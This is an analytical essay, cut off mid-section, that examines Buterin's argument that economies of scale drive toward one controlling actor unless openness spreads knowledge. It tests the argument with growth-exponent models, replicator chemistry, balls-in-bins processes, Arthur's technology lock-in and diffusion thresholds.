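# Economies of scale, openness and the drift toward a single controlling actor

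## The argument and its premises

A producer enjoys economies of scale when a larger operation gets more output from each unit of resources than a smaller one does. A baker who swaps a twenty-loaf oven for a forty-loaf one doubles the bread without doubling the rent or the hours spent watching the oven. Economists mostly apply the idea to the cost of goods. Applied to progress, meaning the growth of an actor's own wealth, knowledge and power, it has a more troubling consequence: if size makes an actor grow faster, the largest actor pulls away from all the others, and may in the end control everything. (An actor is any firm, state, bloc or other body that holds resources and decides as one.)

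Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, uses this reasoning to argue for open technology. In his example, a leader with twice a follower's resources makes more than twice the progress because of economies of scale. The next year, the leader has 2.02 times the follower's resources, and the ratio keeps rising.

A leader needs only a small growth advantage to raise its ratio to a follower from 2 to 2.02. Suppose the leader has 200 units and the follower has 100, and the follower adds 10 over the year. With no advantage of scale, the leader would add 20. The gap would widen from 100 units to 110, but the ratio would stay at 2, as it does whenever both grow at the same percentage rate. To reach a ratio of 2.02, the leader has to add 22.2 units, growing by 11.1 per cent while the follower grows by 10. The argument is about whether anything cancels those extra 1.1 percentage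 points.

### Two statements, six months apart

The argument comes from Buterin's blog post *Why I used to prefer permissive licenses and now favor copyleft* (7 July 2025), and he returns to it in his essay *Balance of power* (30 December 2025). The July post, which is mostly about software, explains why he has warmed to copyleft, a family of licences that let anyone reuse a work on condition that they share what they make from it on the same terms. The argument from scale is the last of his three reasons, and according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin advocates copyleft to counter tech monopolies*, he drew it from the ideas of the economist Glen Weyl. Buterin holds that, given economies of scale, simple mathematics shows that a nonzero degree of openness is the only way to avoid a world in which one entity controls everything.

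Economies of scale have not yet produced a single controlling actor, even though the mathematics is simple. Buterin's explanation in July is diffusion, the spread of knowledge, skill or technology from those who have it to those who do not, by any route and with or without the holder's consent. In his examples, talented people carry ideas between companies and countries, poor countries catch up by trading with rich ones, and industrial spies make it hard for anyone to keep an innovation to themselves.

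Openness is narrower than diffusion. It is the degree to which an actor lets others obtain, study, change and build on what it makes, by choice or because the law requires it. If a restaurant's sauce recipe spreads because its cook leaves, that is diffusion but not openness. Almost none of the historical brakes Buterin lists are forms of openness. Spying, for example, spreads a company's knowledge without its consent. If he has the history right, it shows that the world has needed diffusion. To make the case for openness, he also needs to show that involuntary diffusion is declining. He argues that sellers once had to hand over a good deal of technical knowledge with a product, because a buyer could take it apart, whereas sellers of closed software and hardware can now let customers use a product while keeping the power to modify and control it.

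In December Buterin argues that two things kept the world balanced, diffusion and diseconomies of scale, meaning costs that rise faster than size, such as those of communication, supervision and distance. He now thinks that both are failing, because automation lowers the costs of size while closed products block diffusion. The July post already mentions that high management costs and the difficulty of meeting local needs used to limit large organisations, and that digital technology has made very large systems of control possible. But it includes these points in a list of recent trends, whereas in December he presents the costs of size as a main factor alongside diffusion.

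If the costs of size ever held leaders back by themselves, then openness was not the only way to avoid a single controller at that time. It could only have become the only way later, once automation had removed that restraint. The December version therefore depends on an empirical claim about how far automation has gone, which simple mathematics cannot settle.

Buterin's conclusion in the July post concerns a single entity that controls *everything*. The press took the post as a narrower warning about monopolies. CryptoSlate used that word, and ForkLog wrote of "the threat of market monopolization". A monopolist in search engines or shipping controls one market, under laws that somebody else makes. An entity that controls everything is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It is like a block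 of flats with one owner, where the tenants choose their own furniture but cannot overrule the landlord. Bostrom's term is neutral about who decides and how well (a democratic world government would count), so showing that a singleton would be bad takes further argument. Buterin assumes that the outcome should be avoided.

### The argument step by step

Buterin gives the argument in a few sentences and leaves several steps unspoken. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

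1. An actor's progress rises more than proportionally with its resources.
2. Progress turns into further resources.
3. No cost of size cancels the larger actor's advantage.
4. Too little of what the leader knows and makes spreads to the followers.
5. So the lead ratio (the leader's resources divided by the follower's) grows without limit.
6. Overwhelming resources give control over everyone else.

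The premises imply that one actor ends up in control. Anyone who wants to avoid that has to make one of them false. Buterin picks premise 4, so some openness is needed.

Ordinary economies of scale are not enough for premise 1, though the two are easy to confuse. The baker with the big oven earns a better margin on each loaf than her rival across the street. That makes her richer than the rival, perhaps permanently, but it doesn't yet make her bakery *grow* faster. In CryptoSlate's summary of the argument, twice the resources produce more than twice the output, which describes the baker. Buterin writes of progress, and getting from output to progress requires premise 2. The baker must spend her extra profit on more ovens and find customers for the extra bread. If she spends the money on holidays, or if the town already has all the bread it can eat, she keeps her better margin but the lead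 ratio doesn't change. The same is true of a firm that pays out its profits to shareholders, or a state that spends the proceeds of growth on pensions.

There is also a small gap in the argument, because a ratio that rises every year need not rise without limit. A lead ratio could go from 2 to 2.02, then to 2.03, then to 2.035, and keep rising towards 2.04 without ever passing it. One would expect this if economies of scale were strong among small actors and faded among large ones, as they do in many industries once a plant reaches an efficient size. Premise 5 therefore requires the advantage of size to persist at every size the leader passes through. Buterin's graphs in the July post rest on this assumption. One shows proportional growth, in which a small initial difference stays small, and the other shows growth that speeds up with size, in which the same difference becomes enormous. Far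 more people would agree that economies of scale exist than that real actors resemble the second graph at every size.

Premise 6 takes the argument from wealth to power. Italy's economy is roughly a thousand times the size of San Marino's, yet San Marino, which Italy surrounds, is still an independent republic. So a follower can stay free despite a huge lead ratio, as long as the leader doesn't want to take over or law and custom restrain it. Buterin acknowledges this in July, remarking that if mechanisms for protecting rights were perfect, the rise of others would pose no direct threat, and that the danger comes from a world in which coercion is more likely and harder to predict. He thinks political instability, within and between countries, is pushing the world that way. He lists this with several other trends as threats to the old balance, but instability makes a given lead more dangerous,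 whereas closed products and cheaper management make the lead bigger.

The effect of another trend on the list, the acceleration of technological progress, is less clear. If everyone speeds up equally, the ratio follows the same path in fewer years. That matters only if the forces that hold the ratio down don't speed up too, and some of them probably don't. A worker who changes jobs every five years carries out five years' worth of secrets, and five years may now be most of the time it takes to settle who leads. But those secrets also cover more progress than they used to. Buterin doesn't say which effect he expects to be larger.

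### What "nonzero openness is needed" can mean

Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion conflates three claims that are not equally plausible: that openness is necessary, that it is sufficient, and that any amount of it is enough.

The July post explicitly claims necessity, using the words "the only way" or something very close to them. Yet other things could stop the drift. In the example, the leader ended the year with 222.2 units and the follower with 110. An annual tax of one per cent on the leader's resources would bring the ratio back to 2, even if nobody received the revenue. A court could also split the leader in two. Or the followers could combine, since three of them with 110 units each have more than one leader with 222.2 (though if they merge so completely that they decide as one, they become a new leader). Buterin complains in July that governments have become less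 willing to regulate monopolies. His complaint makes little sense unless regulation had helped slow the drift.

Buterin might reply that each of these remedies requires somebody strong enough to overrule the leader. A firm answers to a tax office, but a state that outgrows all the others answers to nobody, and a leader who is far enough ahead can ignore courts and alliances. Diffusion differs because people who already have the knowledge need no one's permission to use it. This reply has some force, but it fits poorly with the remedies Buterin favours. He wants stronger measures to encourage or even force diffusion, and his examples, such as the European Union's rules on common charging ports and China's on technology transfer, are acts of government. Copyleft depends less on the state, since its leverage comes from "giving access to some code only to those who open up theirs", as The Block's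 *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025) quotes him. But a copyleft licence still needs courts to enforce it, and a leader who can defy a tax can also defy a licence. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that diffusion is the one remaining check when nobody can overrule the leader, followers can't or won't combine, and size no longer brings disadvantages. Someone still has to show that these conditions hold.

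Buterin's wording doesn't commit him to the claim that openness is sufficient as well as necessary. A follower who learns a technique but lacks the resources to use it is hardly better off than before. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has this sort of worry about artificial intelligence. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) rejects "openness at all costs" as the answer to concentration and asks instead for "a serious research commons with the resources to compete". If he is right, openness has to come with the means to use what is shared.

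The effect of openness also depends on who is open. When followers publish their work, the leader can read it too, and may well benefit more from it because it has more people and machines. General openness helps the followers catch up only if they gain more from the leader's work than the leader gains from theirs, in proportion to what each already has.

Taken literally, "nonzero" means that any amount reaching the follower from outside is enough, however small, and nothing in the argument supports that. To hold the ratio at 2 in the example, the follower would have to gain 11.1 units in the year instead of 10, so at least 1.1 units must come from outside, about a twentieth of the leader's total gain. If only half of that arrives, the ratio still rises, at about half the speed. The amount must therefore reach a threshold, and the mathematics that Buterin appeals to shows only that this threshold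 is above zero.

Buterin probably never meant the word so literally. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* reports his view that a closed race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could centralise decisions about the technology. The specific remedies he proposes include broader access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He would have no reason to ask for broader access if he thought any amount of access, however small, was enough.

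### The comparison with Piketty

Buterin likens his argument to the one that the French economist Thomas Piketty made famous in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). In Piketty's argument, r is the average rate of return on capital and g is the economy's growth rate. When r is greater than g, existing fortunes grow faster than output and wages, provided their owners reinvest most of the return. If r is 5 per cent and g is 1 per cent, a fortune keeps pace with the economy when its owner reinvests only a fifth of the return, and grows faster than the economy when the owner reinvests more.

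In both arguments, a small difference in growth rates compounds into a large difference in power. But r greater than g does not by itself produce a single winner. Suppose that two families own fortunes of 100 and 200, and both earn 5 per cent and reinvest all of it. Both grow richer relative to people who live on wages, but the larger fortune stays twice the size of the smaller. Buterin's result requires the larger fortune to earn a higher rate than the smaller one. Piketty has some evidence that this happens, and it is closer to Buterin's premise 1 than r greater than g is. He reports that between 1980 and 2010 the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned about 10 per cent a year after inflation, while American university endowments of under 100 million dollars earned about 6 per cent.

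Their remedies also differ. Piketty proposes a progressive global tax on capital, which would take back part of what the advantage yields each year but leave its source alone. Buterin would spread the technology itself, so that the followers' growth rate rises towards the leader's. Piketty's tax would also stop the drift if governments could agree to levy it, but he called the idea utopian.

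## How a small lead grows

A lead ratio that rises from 2 to 2.02 in a year may be the beginning of a takeover, or it may creep up to 2.1 and stop there. Which of these happens depends on how an actor's growth rate changes as the actor gets bigger. A growth law with a single power in it is enough to show the possibilities:

dx/dt = g x^p

Here x is an actor's resources, dx/dt is how much they grow per year, g measures how efficiently the actor turns resources into growth, and p is the growth exponent. We assume for now that g and p are the same for every actor and that there is no diffusion.

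### Exponents below, at and above 1

Divide both sides by x, and the result is the actor's percentage growth rate, g x^(p−1). An actor twice the size of another therefore grows 2^(p−1) times as fast. The lead ratio r changes according to the difference between the two growth rates. If the follower is growing at a rate a, the leader is growing at a × r^(p−1), and so

dr/dt = a r (r^(p−1) − 1)

When p equals 1, the bracket is zero for any ratio. Growth is then proportional, and the lead stays the same unless chance changes it.

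With p below 1, the bracket is negative for as long as the leader is ahead, and the ratio falls towards 1. Suppose p = 1/2, the follower has 100 units and the leader has 200. If the follower initially grows at 5 per cent, the leader initially grows at only 3.5 per cent, and after fifty years the ratio is down to 1.4. But the leader still adds more units each year than the follower, so the gap between them widens from 100 units to about 204 over the same period. Someone who watched the gap instead of the ratio would think the leader's advantage was growing.

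Even a slight departure from 1 matters over a long period, as von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, found when they applied the law to bank interest. At 5 per cent and p = 1, a century of continuous compounding multiplies any deposit by 148. Lower p to 0.99, and the century multiplies a deposit of one euro by 132 but a deposit of a billion euros by only 54. (The two men, a chemist and a biologist, suggest that central banks could use p to restrain inequality.)

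When p is above 1 (superlinear growth), the bracket is positive and increases with r. A bigger lead therefore widens the difference in growth rates, which increases the lead further. Nothing in the equation slows this down, so the ratio has no upper limit.

### Buterin's numbers

The exponent p implied by Buterin's example depends on the follower's growth rate, which he doesn't give. If the follower grows by 5 per cent, from 100 units to 105, the leader must grow by 6.05 per cent, from 200 to 212.1, for the ratio to reach 2.02. The leader is twice the follower's size and grows 1.21 times as fast, so 2^(p−1) = 1.21, and p is about 1.28.

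The law has an exact solution for any p other than 1:

x(t) = [x(0)^(1−p) + (1−p) g t]^(1/(1−p))

If 5 and 6.05 per cent are the growth rates at the starting moment and both actors grow continuously, the leader has about 2.3 times the follower's resources after ten years, 3.6 times after thirty and 19 times after fifty. For the first decade or two, telling this apart from proportional growth would take good statistics. By year 50 the leader is growing at 36 per cent a year and the follower at 16, and just after year 60 the leader's resources become infinite in the mathematical solution.

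When the leader's resources become infinite, the follower has nearly 600 times what it started with. Anyone who measures progress by whether each actor is better off than before would see nothing wrong until very late.

The date is also fairly insensitive to the assumed growth rate. If the follower grows at 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, the same rise from 2 to 2.02 implies a smaller exponent, about 1.15, because a difference of one percentage point is a smaller proportion of the follower's growth. But the leader and follower both also grow faster, so the leader's resources still become infinite around year 60.

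### What an infinite value means

No actor can own an infinite amount of anything, so if the solution becomes infinite in year 60, the law must stop being true before then, however well it fits today. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with p close to 2, to two thousand years of world population estimates. Their curve reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The population's growth rate peaked within a few years of their article, and the population is now a little over 8 billion.

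So the growth law alone isn't enough to conclude that one actor ends up with everything. The outcome also depends on how the law stops holding. If growth becomes proportional for everybody in year 40, the ratio stays at 5.9, which is a big lead but well short of total control. If each actor has its own limit, such as the land within its borders, the leader reaches its limit first and the follower catches up.

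The outcome is worse for the follower when both actors draw on one common stock. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) studies populations that follow the growth law with p below 1. It compares free growth with growth in which the total stays constant because every population also suffers losses at the same percentage rate. The shares pass through the same values in both cases, but at different times. This is also true for p above 1, where free growth would make the leader infinitely large in year 60. With a constant total, the leader's share approaches 100 per cent instead. In a finite world, unlimited growth of the lead ratio therefore means that the leader comes to hold nearly everything, but only if the law holds until the available resources are nearly exhausted. A good fit for two actors who each own a thousandth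 of the world is little evidence that the law would hold for that long.

### Economies of scale that fade

The growth law with p above 1 includes the assumption that the advantage of size never weakens, so doubling in size raises the growth rate by the same factor for a corner shop as for an empire. Spreading a fixed cost, the most familiar economy of scale, is a counterexample because its advantage weakens as size increases.

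Suppose that every actor earns a return m on its resources and pays a fixed cost F each year, for a head office or a laboratory, whatever its size:

dx/dt = m x − F

The growth rate is m − F/x. It rises with size at every size, because a larger actor spreads the head office over more resources. So there are economies of scale throughout, they feed into growth, and the leader's ratio goes up every single year. But the growth rate can never exceed m, and once both actors are large, both are close to it. Solving the equation shows that each actor's resources in excess of F/m grow by the same percentage. The lead ratio therefore tends to

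(leader's starting size − F/m) / (follower's starting size − F/m)

If the follower starts at 1, the leader at 2, and F/m is 0.1, the ratio of leader to follower keeps rising from 2 toward a limit of 1.9/0.9, or about 2.11.

This approach can even fit Buterin's own numbers. Suppose the follower starts with 100 units and the leader with 200, with m at 7.1 per cent and F at 2.1 units a year. In the first year the follower gains 7.1 − 2.1 = 5 units and the leader gains 14.2 − 2.1 = 12.1. These are the same gains as before, and the ratio rises from 2 to 2.02, but it now tends to 2.42. The table shows the lead ratio under four assumptions, each with the follower initially growing at 5 per cent.

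| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | Fixed cost | p = 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 1.63 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 2.70 |
| 30 | 1.53 | 2.00 | 2.35 | 3.57 |
| 40 | 1.46 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 5.88 |
| 50 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 19.1 |

After ten years the last two columns differ by less than a tenth. With only a decade of data and the usual measurement errors, it would be hard to tell the two cases apart, even though the lead levels off at 2.42 in one and grows without limit in the other. The step from 2 to 2.02 is compatible with both, so it can't show that the advantage of size will persist, which Buterin's argument requires.

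The counterexample assumes that the follower starts comfortably above F/m, the size at which an actor just covers its fixed cost, and that this cost stays constant. A follower that starts below F/m shrinks until it has nothing left. If the fixed cost rises by the same 7.1 per cent a year as the return on resources, the ratio reaches 3.7 by year 30, the follower goes bankrupt in year 48, and the leader goes bankrupt in year 95. Whether fixed costs are a harmless source of scale economies therefore depends on whether they rise as the actors grow.

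### Survival of everybody, of the fittest, of the common

In the 1970s the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster used growth laws with different exponents to study how self-copying molecules compete. Biologists and chemists have since worked out which competitors survive under each law, including when some are more efficient than others.

Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry describe two types of molecule, A and B, in a reactor with a steady inflow of food and an outflow of product. Each type has its own efficiency, which corresponds to g. If p is 1/2, the two types coexist permanently, and the ratio of their final amounts is the square of the ratio of their efficiencies, regardless of the starting amounts. A type with a tenth of the other's efficiency therefore survives at a hundredth of the other's numbers. If p is 1, the more efficient type drives out the other, again regardless of the starting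 amounts. If p is 2, the type with the higher value of efficiency multiplied by initial concentration wins, so the less efficient type can win if its head start is large enough. Karev and Koonin give the usual names for these outcomes: survival of everybody, survival of the fittest and survival of the common.

With p at 1.28, a follower with half the leader's resources overtakes if it turns resources into growth at least 21 per cent more efficiently. With p at 2, it must be more than twice as efficient. The required advantage grows with the lead ratio, so a follower with a good idea has a better chance early than late.

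Eigen and Schuster thought that life had once gone through a contest of this last kind. They proposed the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps to copy the next, so that the ring grows faster than exponentially. The encyclopaedia article *Hypercycle* explains that once one such ring has won, a newcomer is very unlikely to replace it, even if the newcomer is more efficient. That would account for the fact that all living things share essentially one genetic code. This is an inference about events nearly four billion years ago, which nobody can observe, but it illustrates how p above 1 would leave everybody with the winner's choices, good and bad.

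Exponents below 1 have better experimental support. In 1986 von Kiedrowski made the first artificial molecule that copies itself, a six-base strand of DNA assembled from two three-base pieces. Its growth rate was proportional to the square root of its concentration, because finished strands stick together in pairs and a paired strand can't serve as a template. The more common a type of strand is, the larger the share of its copies that are paired. Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih showed in 1989 that competing molecules of this sort can coexist, and later work has mostly agreed. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts* (2023) summarizes earlier findings that one such type excludes another only in special limiting cases.

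The size of the better competitor's lead still depends on how close p is to 1, because the ratio of the competitors' numbers equals the ratio of their efficiencies raised to the power 1/(1−p). A molecule 20 per cent more efficient than its rival outnumbers it by 1.44 to 1 when p is 1/2, but by about 80 million to 1 when p is 0.99. Szathmáry points out in *A Radically New Way to Tune Compound Interest* that coexistence at such a ratio amounts to extinction in any finite population, since a competitor can't have less than one survivor.

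Every type also survives partly because of a defect in the formula. When p is below 1, the growth rate g x^(p−1) goes to infinity as x goes to zero, so a type close to extinction always recovers. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) models the pairing of strands explicitly, and this protection disappears. A rare strand seldom meets a partner, so it grows at a finite exponential rate. If the outflow removes strands faster than that, the type dies out. The exponent is therefore near 1 for small populations and near 1/2 for large ones, and there is a definite limit to how many types can coexist.

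Kovács and colleagues then added a molecule whose single strands don't pair up with one another, so it grows exponentially at any concentration. It absorbed every increase in the total amount of material, while the amounts of the other types stayed the same. It could come to dominate even if it copied itself more slowly than the others, because strand pairing didn't limit its growth as it did theirs. If diseconomies of scale are what keep real actors in balance, an actor that escapes them while its rivals don't could similarly pull ahead without being better at anything else.

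This evidence shows that p can be measured, and that it has usually been below 1 in the one field where people have measured it carefully, but it includes no measurements of p for firms or states.

### When chance picks the winner

In the model so far, a leader is certain to win if p is above 1 and it is at least as efficient as its rival. But real actors gain resources in lumps (a customer, a contract, a province), and any one lump can go to the actor that is behind. Urn models with feedback add this chance. *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* (Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, 2002) describes a model in which balls land one at a time in bins, and the probability that the next ball lands in a bin with x balls is proportional to x^p. The bins represent rival products, such as messaging services, and the balls represent customers, who prefer the service their friends already use.

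The exponent matters in the same way as before. If it is below 1, the bins end up with equal shares, and if it is above 1, a single bin takes over. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* credits Khanin and Khanin with the stronger result that, above 1, one bin receives every ball after some moment. At exactly 1, with one ball in each of two bins at the start, every final split is equally likely. The results match those for two actors because, if y and x are the numbers of balls in the two bins, dy/dx is on average roughly (y/x)^p, which is also the equation obtained by dividing one actor's growth law by the other's.

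Drinea and colleagues work out what happens when one bin starts with 200 balls and the other with 100, which is Buterin's ratio. With p = 2, the smaller bin is expected to reach only about 200 balls, even if balls are thrown forever. With p = 1.5, it reaches roughly 1,165. By the same approximation, it would reach about 58,000 with p = 1.28, though its share of all the balls would still shrink toward zero. So the closer p is to 1, the longer a follower shares in the growth before the leader takes all of it.

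The smaller bin always has some chance of overtaking the larger, but at the same ratio that chance is lower when there are more balls. If the bins start with 2 balls and 1, and p = 2, the smaller bin has a one in five chance of getting the next ball and drawing level. If they start with 200 and 100, it would need a long run of luck to catch up, and Drinea and colleagues treat the possibility as negligible. When both bins start with a single ball, chance alone decides which one gets ahead. With p = 2, there is an 86 per cent probability that one bin holds five balls or fewer when the system contains 1,000.

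With weak feedback, a monopoly takes a very long time to form. If two bins start with one ball each and p = 1.1, the chance that neither holds more than 80 per cent of the balls is still above 20 per cent after a million balls. *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins* (2023) finds that monopolies in real data are usually weaker than the model predicts, and that there is often more than one very large agent. This may be because real processes have not run long enough, or because p is not above 1 at every size.

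The second of these has an exact test. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) considers urns with any feedback rule, where F(j) is the weight that a bin with j balls has in the draw. One bin gets every ball from some moment on if and only if the sum 1/F(0) + 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + … is finite. For F(j) = j^p, the sum is finite when p is above 1. For a rule like the fixed-cost law, in which the weight is proportional to j minus a constant once j is large, the sum is infinite and there is no monopoly, even though a larger bin always has a more than proportional chance of getting the next ball. As in the table above, an advantage of size brings a monopoly only if it keeps growing fast enough as the bins fill up.

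### Competing technologies and the typewriter keyboard

Urn models don't explain why anyone would follow the crowd. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, derives this behavior from individual choices. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals turned the paper down over six years before the *Economic Journal* published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It has become one of the most cited articles in economics.

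Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one after another in random order, and each chooses once. Half of them (Arthur calls them R-agents) naturally prefer A, and the other half (S-agents) prefer B. But each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because experience improves the design.

Suppose R-agents start out valuing A at 20 points more than B, S-agents value B at 10 points more than A, and every earlier adopter adds one point to a technology's value. As long as neither technology is far ahead, everyone buys their favourite, and A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each purchase, as if decided by a coin toss. If A ever gets more than 10 adopters ahead, S-agents start to buy it too. From then on every buyer chooses A, and each purchase widens its lead. If B gets more than 20 ahead, R-agents switch and every later buyer chooses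 B. One of these outcomes is bound to happen eventually. A is more likely to win, with about two chances in three, because R-agents are harder to convert, but the winner in any given case depends on who happens to arrive early.

Arthur contrasts this with technologies that get less attractive as more people use them, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive once the best dam sites are taken. Buyers then abandon whichever technology gets too far ahead, and the market settles at an even split. Two technologies can also share the market if the benefits of experience eventually run out, so that further adoption stops improving them, and this matters for the fixed-cost example. His model therefore guarantees a single winner only if returns keep increasing, much as the growth law requires p to stay above 1.

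The winning technology need not be the better one. Arthur's most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the bars of his typewriter from jamming. Remington made about a thousand of the machines, employers bought them, typists learned the layout, and teachers taught it. Jamming stopped being a problem long ago, but the layout remains. Arthur mentions in a footnote that August Dvorak's rival 1932 layout was reported to be 35 per cent faster. The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in a 1985 article.

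In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the story is mostly untrue. Much of the evidence for Dvorak's layout came from Dvorak himself or from a wartime US Navy test in which he seems to have been involved. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, typists who retrained on his layout took about a month to recover their old speed, and then improved less than a group who had practised more on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that if a rival technology were much better, someone could profit by getting people to switch. An employer, for example, could pay for the retraining and recover the cost from faster typing. On their view, an inferior standard can last only while the loss from keeping it is smaller than the cost of switching, in which case keeping it is not a mistake.

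David and other defenders answered that lock-in describes how history determines an outcome, which need not be a bad one. Drivers, for example, could have settled on either side of the road. The defenders can also point to other cases. *Path Dependence*, a survey for economic historians, gives the example of railway gauges, where each line gains from matching the lines it connects to. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and paid for much of their development. Cowan reports that light water was considered the inferior technology, but by the time other designs were ready for civilian use, its head start was too great for them to overcome.

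Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on the keyboard. A layout is a fixed design, so researchers can test two side by side, and the tests don't show the large difference that the story depends on. Reactors are harder to judge. Arthur observes that when a technology improves with use, its quality partly depends on how many people have adopted it, so nobody can say how good the rejected designs would be today after sixty years of investment. That makes it equally difficult to prove or disprove that the world chose badly.

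Arthur's claim that a single winner emerges could support Buterin's argument, and Liebowitz and Margolis largely do not challenge it for markets with strong feedback. Buterin does not need the claim that inferior technologies win, because he worries about one actor in control, however capable. But the winner in Arthur's model is a technology, and Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to everyone, expressly excluding patents and trade secrets. The widespread use of QWERTY gives nobody power over typists because any manufacturer may build the keyboard, but Remington would have that power if it still owned the layout and could decide who was allowed to use it.

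## How much diffusion is enough

The growth laws of the last section leave diffusion out, so they can't tell us how much of it a follower needs. One extra term puts it in:

d(ln r)/dt = (e − d) ln r

Here ln r is the natural logarithm of the lead ratio. It is zero when the two actors are equal, and it doubles when the ratio goes from 2 to 4, or from 4 to 16. The left side is the leader's growth rate minus the follower's. The scale advantage, e, makes the leader grow faster by e ln r a year. The catch-up rate, d, gives the follower d ln r a year in extra growth from what it picks up from the leader, which is more when the follower is further behind.

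Neither Buterin nor the economists discussed below use this equation. It is a simplification, useful mainly because it makes the threshold easy to see. The lead widens if e is larger than d and narrows if e is smaller.

### A threshold for two actors

If the ratio rises from 2 to 2.02 in a year without any diffusion, e is about 0.0143. At that rate ln r doubles every 49 years, so the ratio squares. It goes from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256, and passes 65,000 within 200 years. The table shows what different catch-up rates do to the same 2:1 lead.

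| Year | d = 0 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.0143 | d = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 18 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| 200 | 160,000 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

With d at 0.01 the follower gets about seven-tenths of the diffusion it needs, and the lead still grows without limit.

Too little diffusion is still much better than none. At d = 0.01 the lead takes 163 years to go from 2 to 4, instead of 49 without diffusion, and a lot can happen to a leader in the extra century. The follower needs about one percentage point a year of extra growth from outside at a ratio of 2:1, and 3.3 points at 10:1. But the equation assumes that the follower also learns more when it is further behind, so the same d is enough at every ratio. Much of what follows depends on whether that assumption is true.

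### When growth speeds up

The equation also treats e as a constant, but e varies under the growth law dx/dt = g x^p. When the lead is small, e is roughly (p − 1) times the follower's growth rate. If p is above 1, growth rates rise as the actors get bigger, and the threshold rises with them.

Take the earlier case, with p at 1.28 and the follower growing at 5 per cent. To hold the ratio at 2, the catch-up rate must be about 1.5 per cent a year at the start. By year 30 it must be 3 per cent, by year 45 it must be 6, and by year 50 it must be 9. (These figures, like the rest of this calculation, come from adding the catch-up term to the growth law. They are not Buterin's.)

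If the catch-up rate stays at 2 per cent throughout, which is well above what the follower needs at first, the ratio falls to 1.95 by about year 14. It then rises, passing 2 again around year 27 and reaching 3.5 by year 50. That is far below the 19 it would have reached without diffusion, but it is climbing fast. Anyone who watched the ratio for the first 25 years would have concluded that diffusion was sufficient.

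Buterin leaves open whether faster technological progress makes the drift worse. In the equation, it does. The catch-up rate, d, is the fraction of the (logarithmic) gap that the follower closes each year, so it already accounts for departing workers carrying out more valuable secrets when progress is faster. If everyone's growth doubles and people change jobs as often as before, d stays the same and e doubles. Only channels that speed up with progress, such as taking apart each new product as it comes out, keep pace with the threshold.

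### Drawing on a shared stock

A firm can learn from a leader by getting a finished design, which benefits it at once, or by reading the leader's research, which gives it nothing to sell yet but speeds up its own work. The catch-up term describes the first kind of benefit. Openness in research often gives the second, which a different model fits better. That model is also an illustration, built on the growth law rather than taken from the literature.

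Let each actor's growth rate depend on all the knowledge it can use, which is its own plus a share s of the other's. If the follower has 1 unit and the leader has r, the leader can use r + s units and the follower 1 + s r. The leader then grows faster than the follower by the factor

((r + s) / (1 + s r))^(p−1)

When s = 0, the two share nothing and the old growth law applies. When s = 1, they use the same stock and grow at the same rate, so the lead doesn't change. For any s between 0 and 1, the leader has the larger stock and still pulls away.

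Partial sharing slows the drift considerably. At a ratio of 2, with p at 1.28 as before, a leader that shares nothing grows 21 per cent faster than the follower. If each shares half of what it knows, the leader grows only 6 per cent faster, and if each shares nine-tenths, 1 per cent faster. But the benefit fades as the lead widens, because the follower has less and less of value to share in return, while the half that the leader withholds grows. With half of everything shared, an overwhelmingly large leader again grows 21 per cent faster than the follower.

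In this model, the leader's relative lead grows unless sharing is complete, and even complete sharing only keeps it constant. A follower that started at half the leader's size stays at half.

The result depends on the sharing being mutual. If only the leader shares, and none of the follower's knowledge overlaps with the leader's, the follower gains ground whenever s is above 1 − 1/r. This threshold is half of the leader's knowledge when the leader is ahead 2:1 and nine-tenths at 10:1, which is a reason to open up the leader early. However, if the leader already knows everything the follower knows, only complete sharing stops the drift, even when the leader is the only one sharing.

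### Learning from the frontier

Economists have modelled catch-up since the 1960s, mostly to explain why some countries stay poor. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with American farmers. Farmers with more schooling tended to adopt productive new methods earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because educated farmers could tell promising ideas from bad ones. A farmer who couldn't was prudent to wait until a better educated friend had succeeded with the method.

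Their model distinguishes the best technology that anyone knows how to use, T, from the technology in actual use, A:

dA/dt = Φ(h) (T − A)

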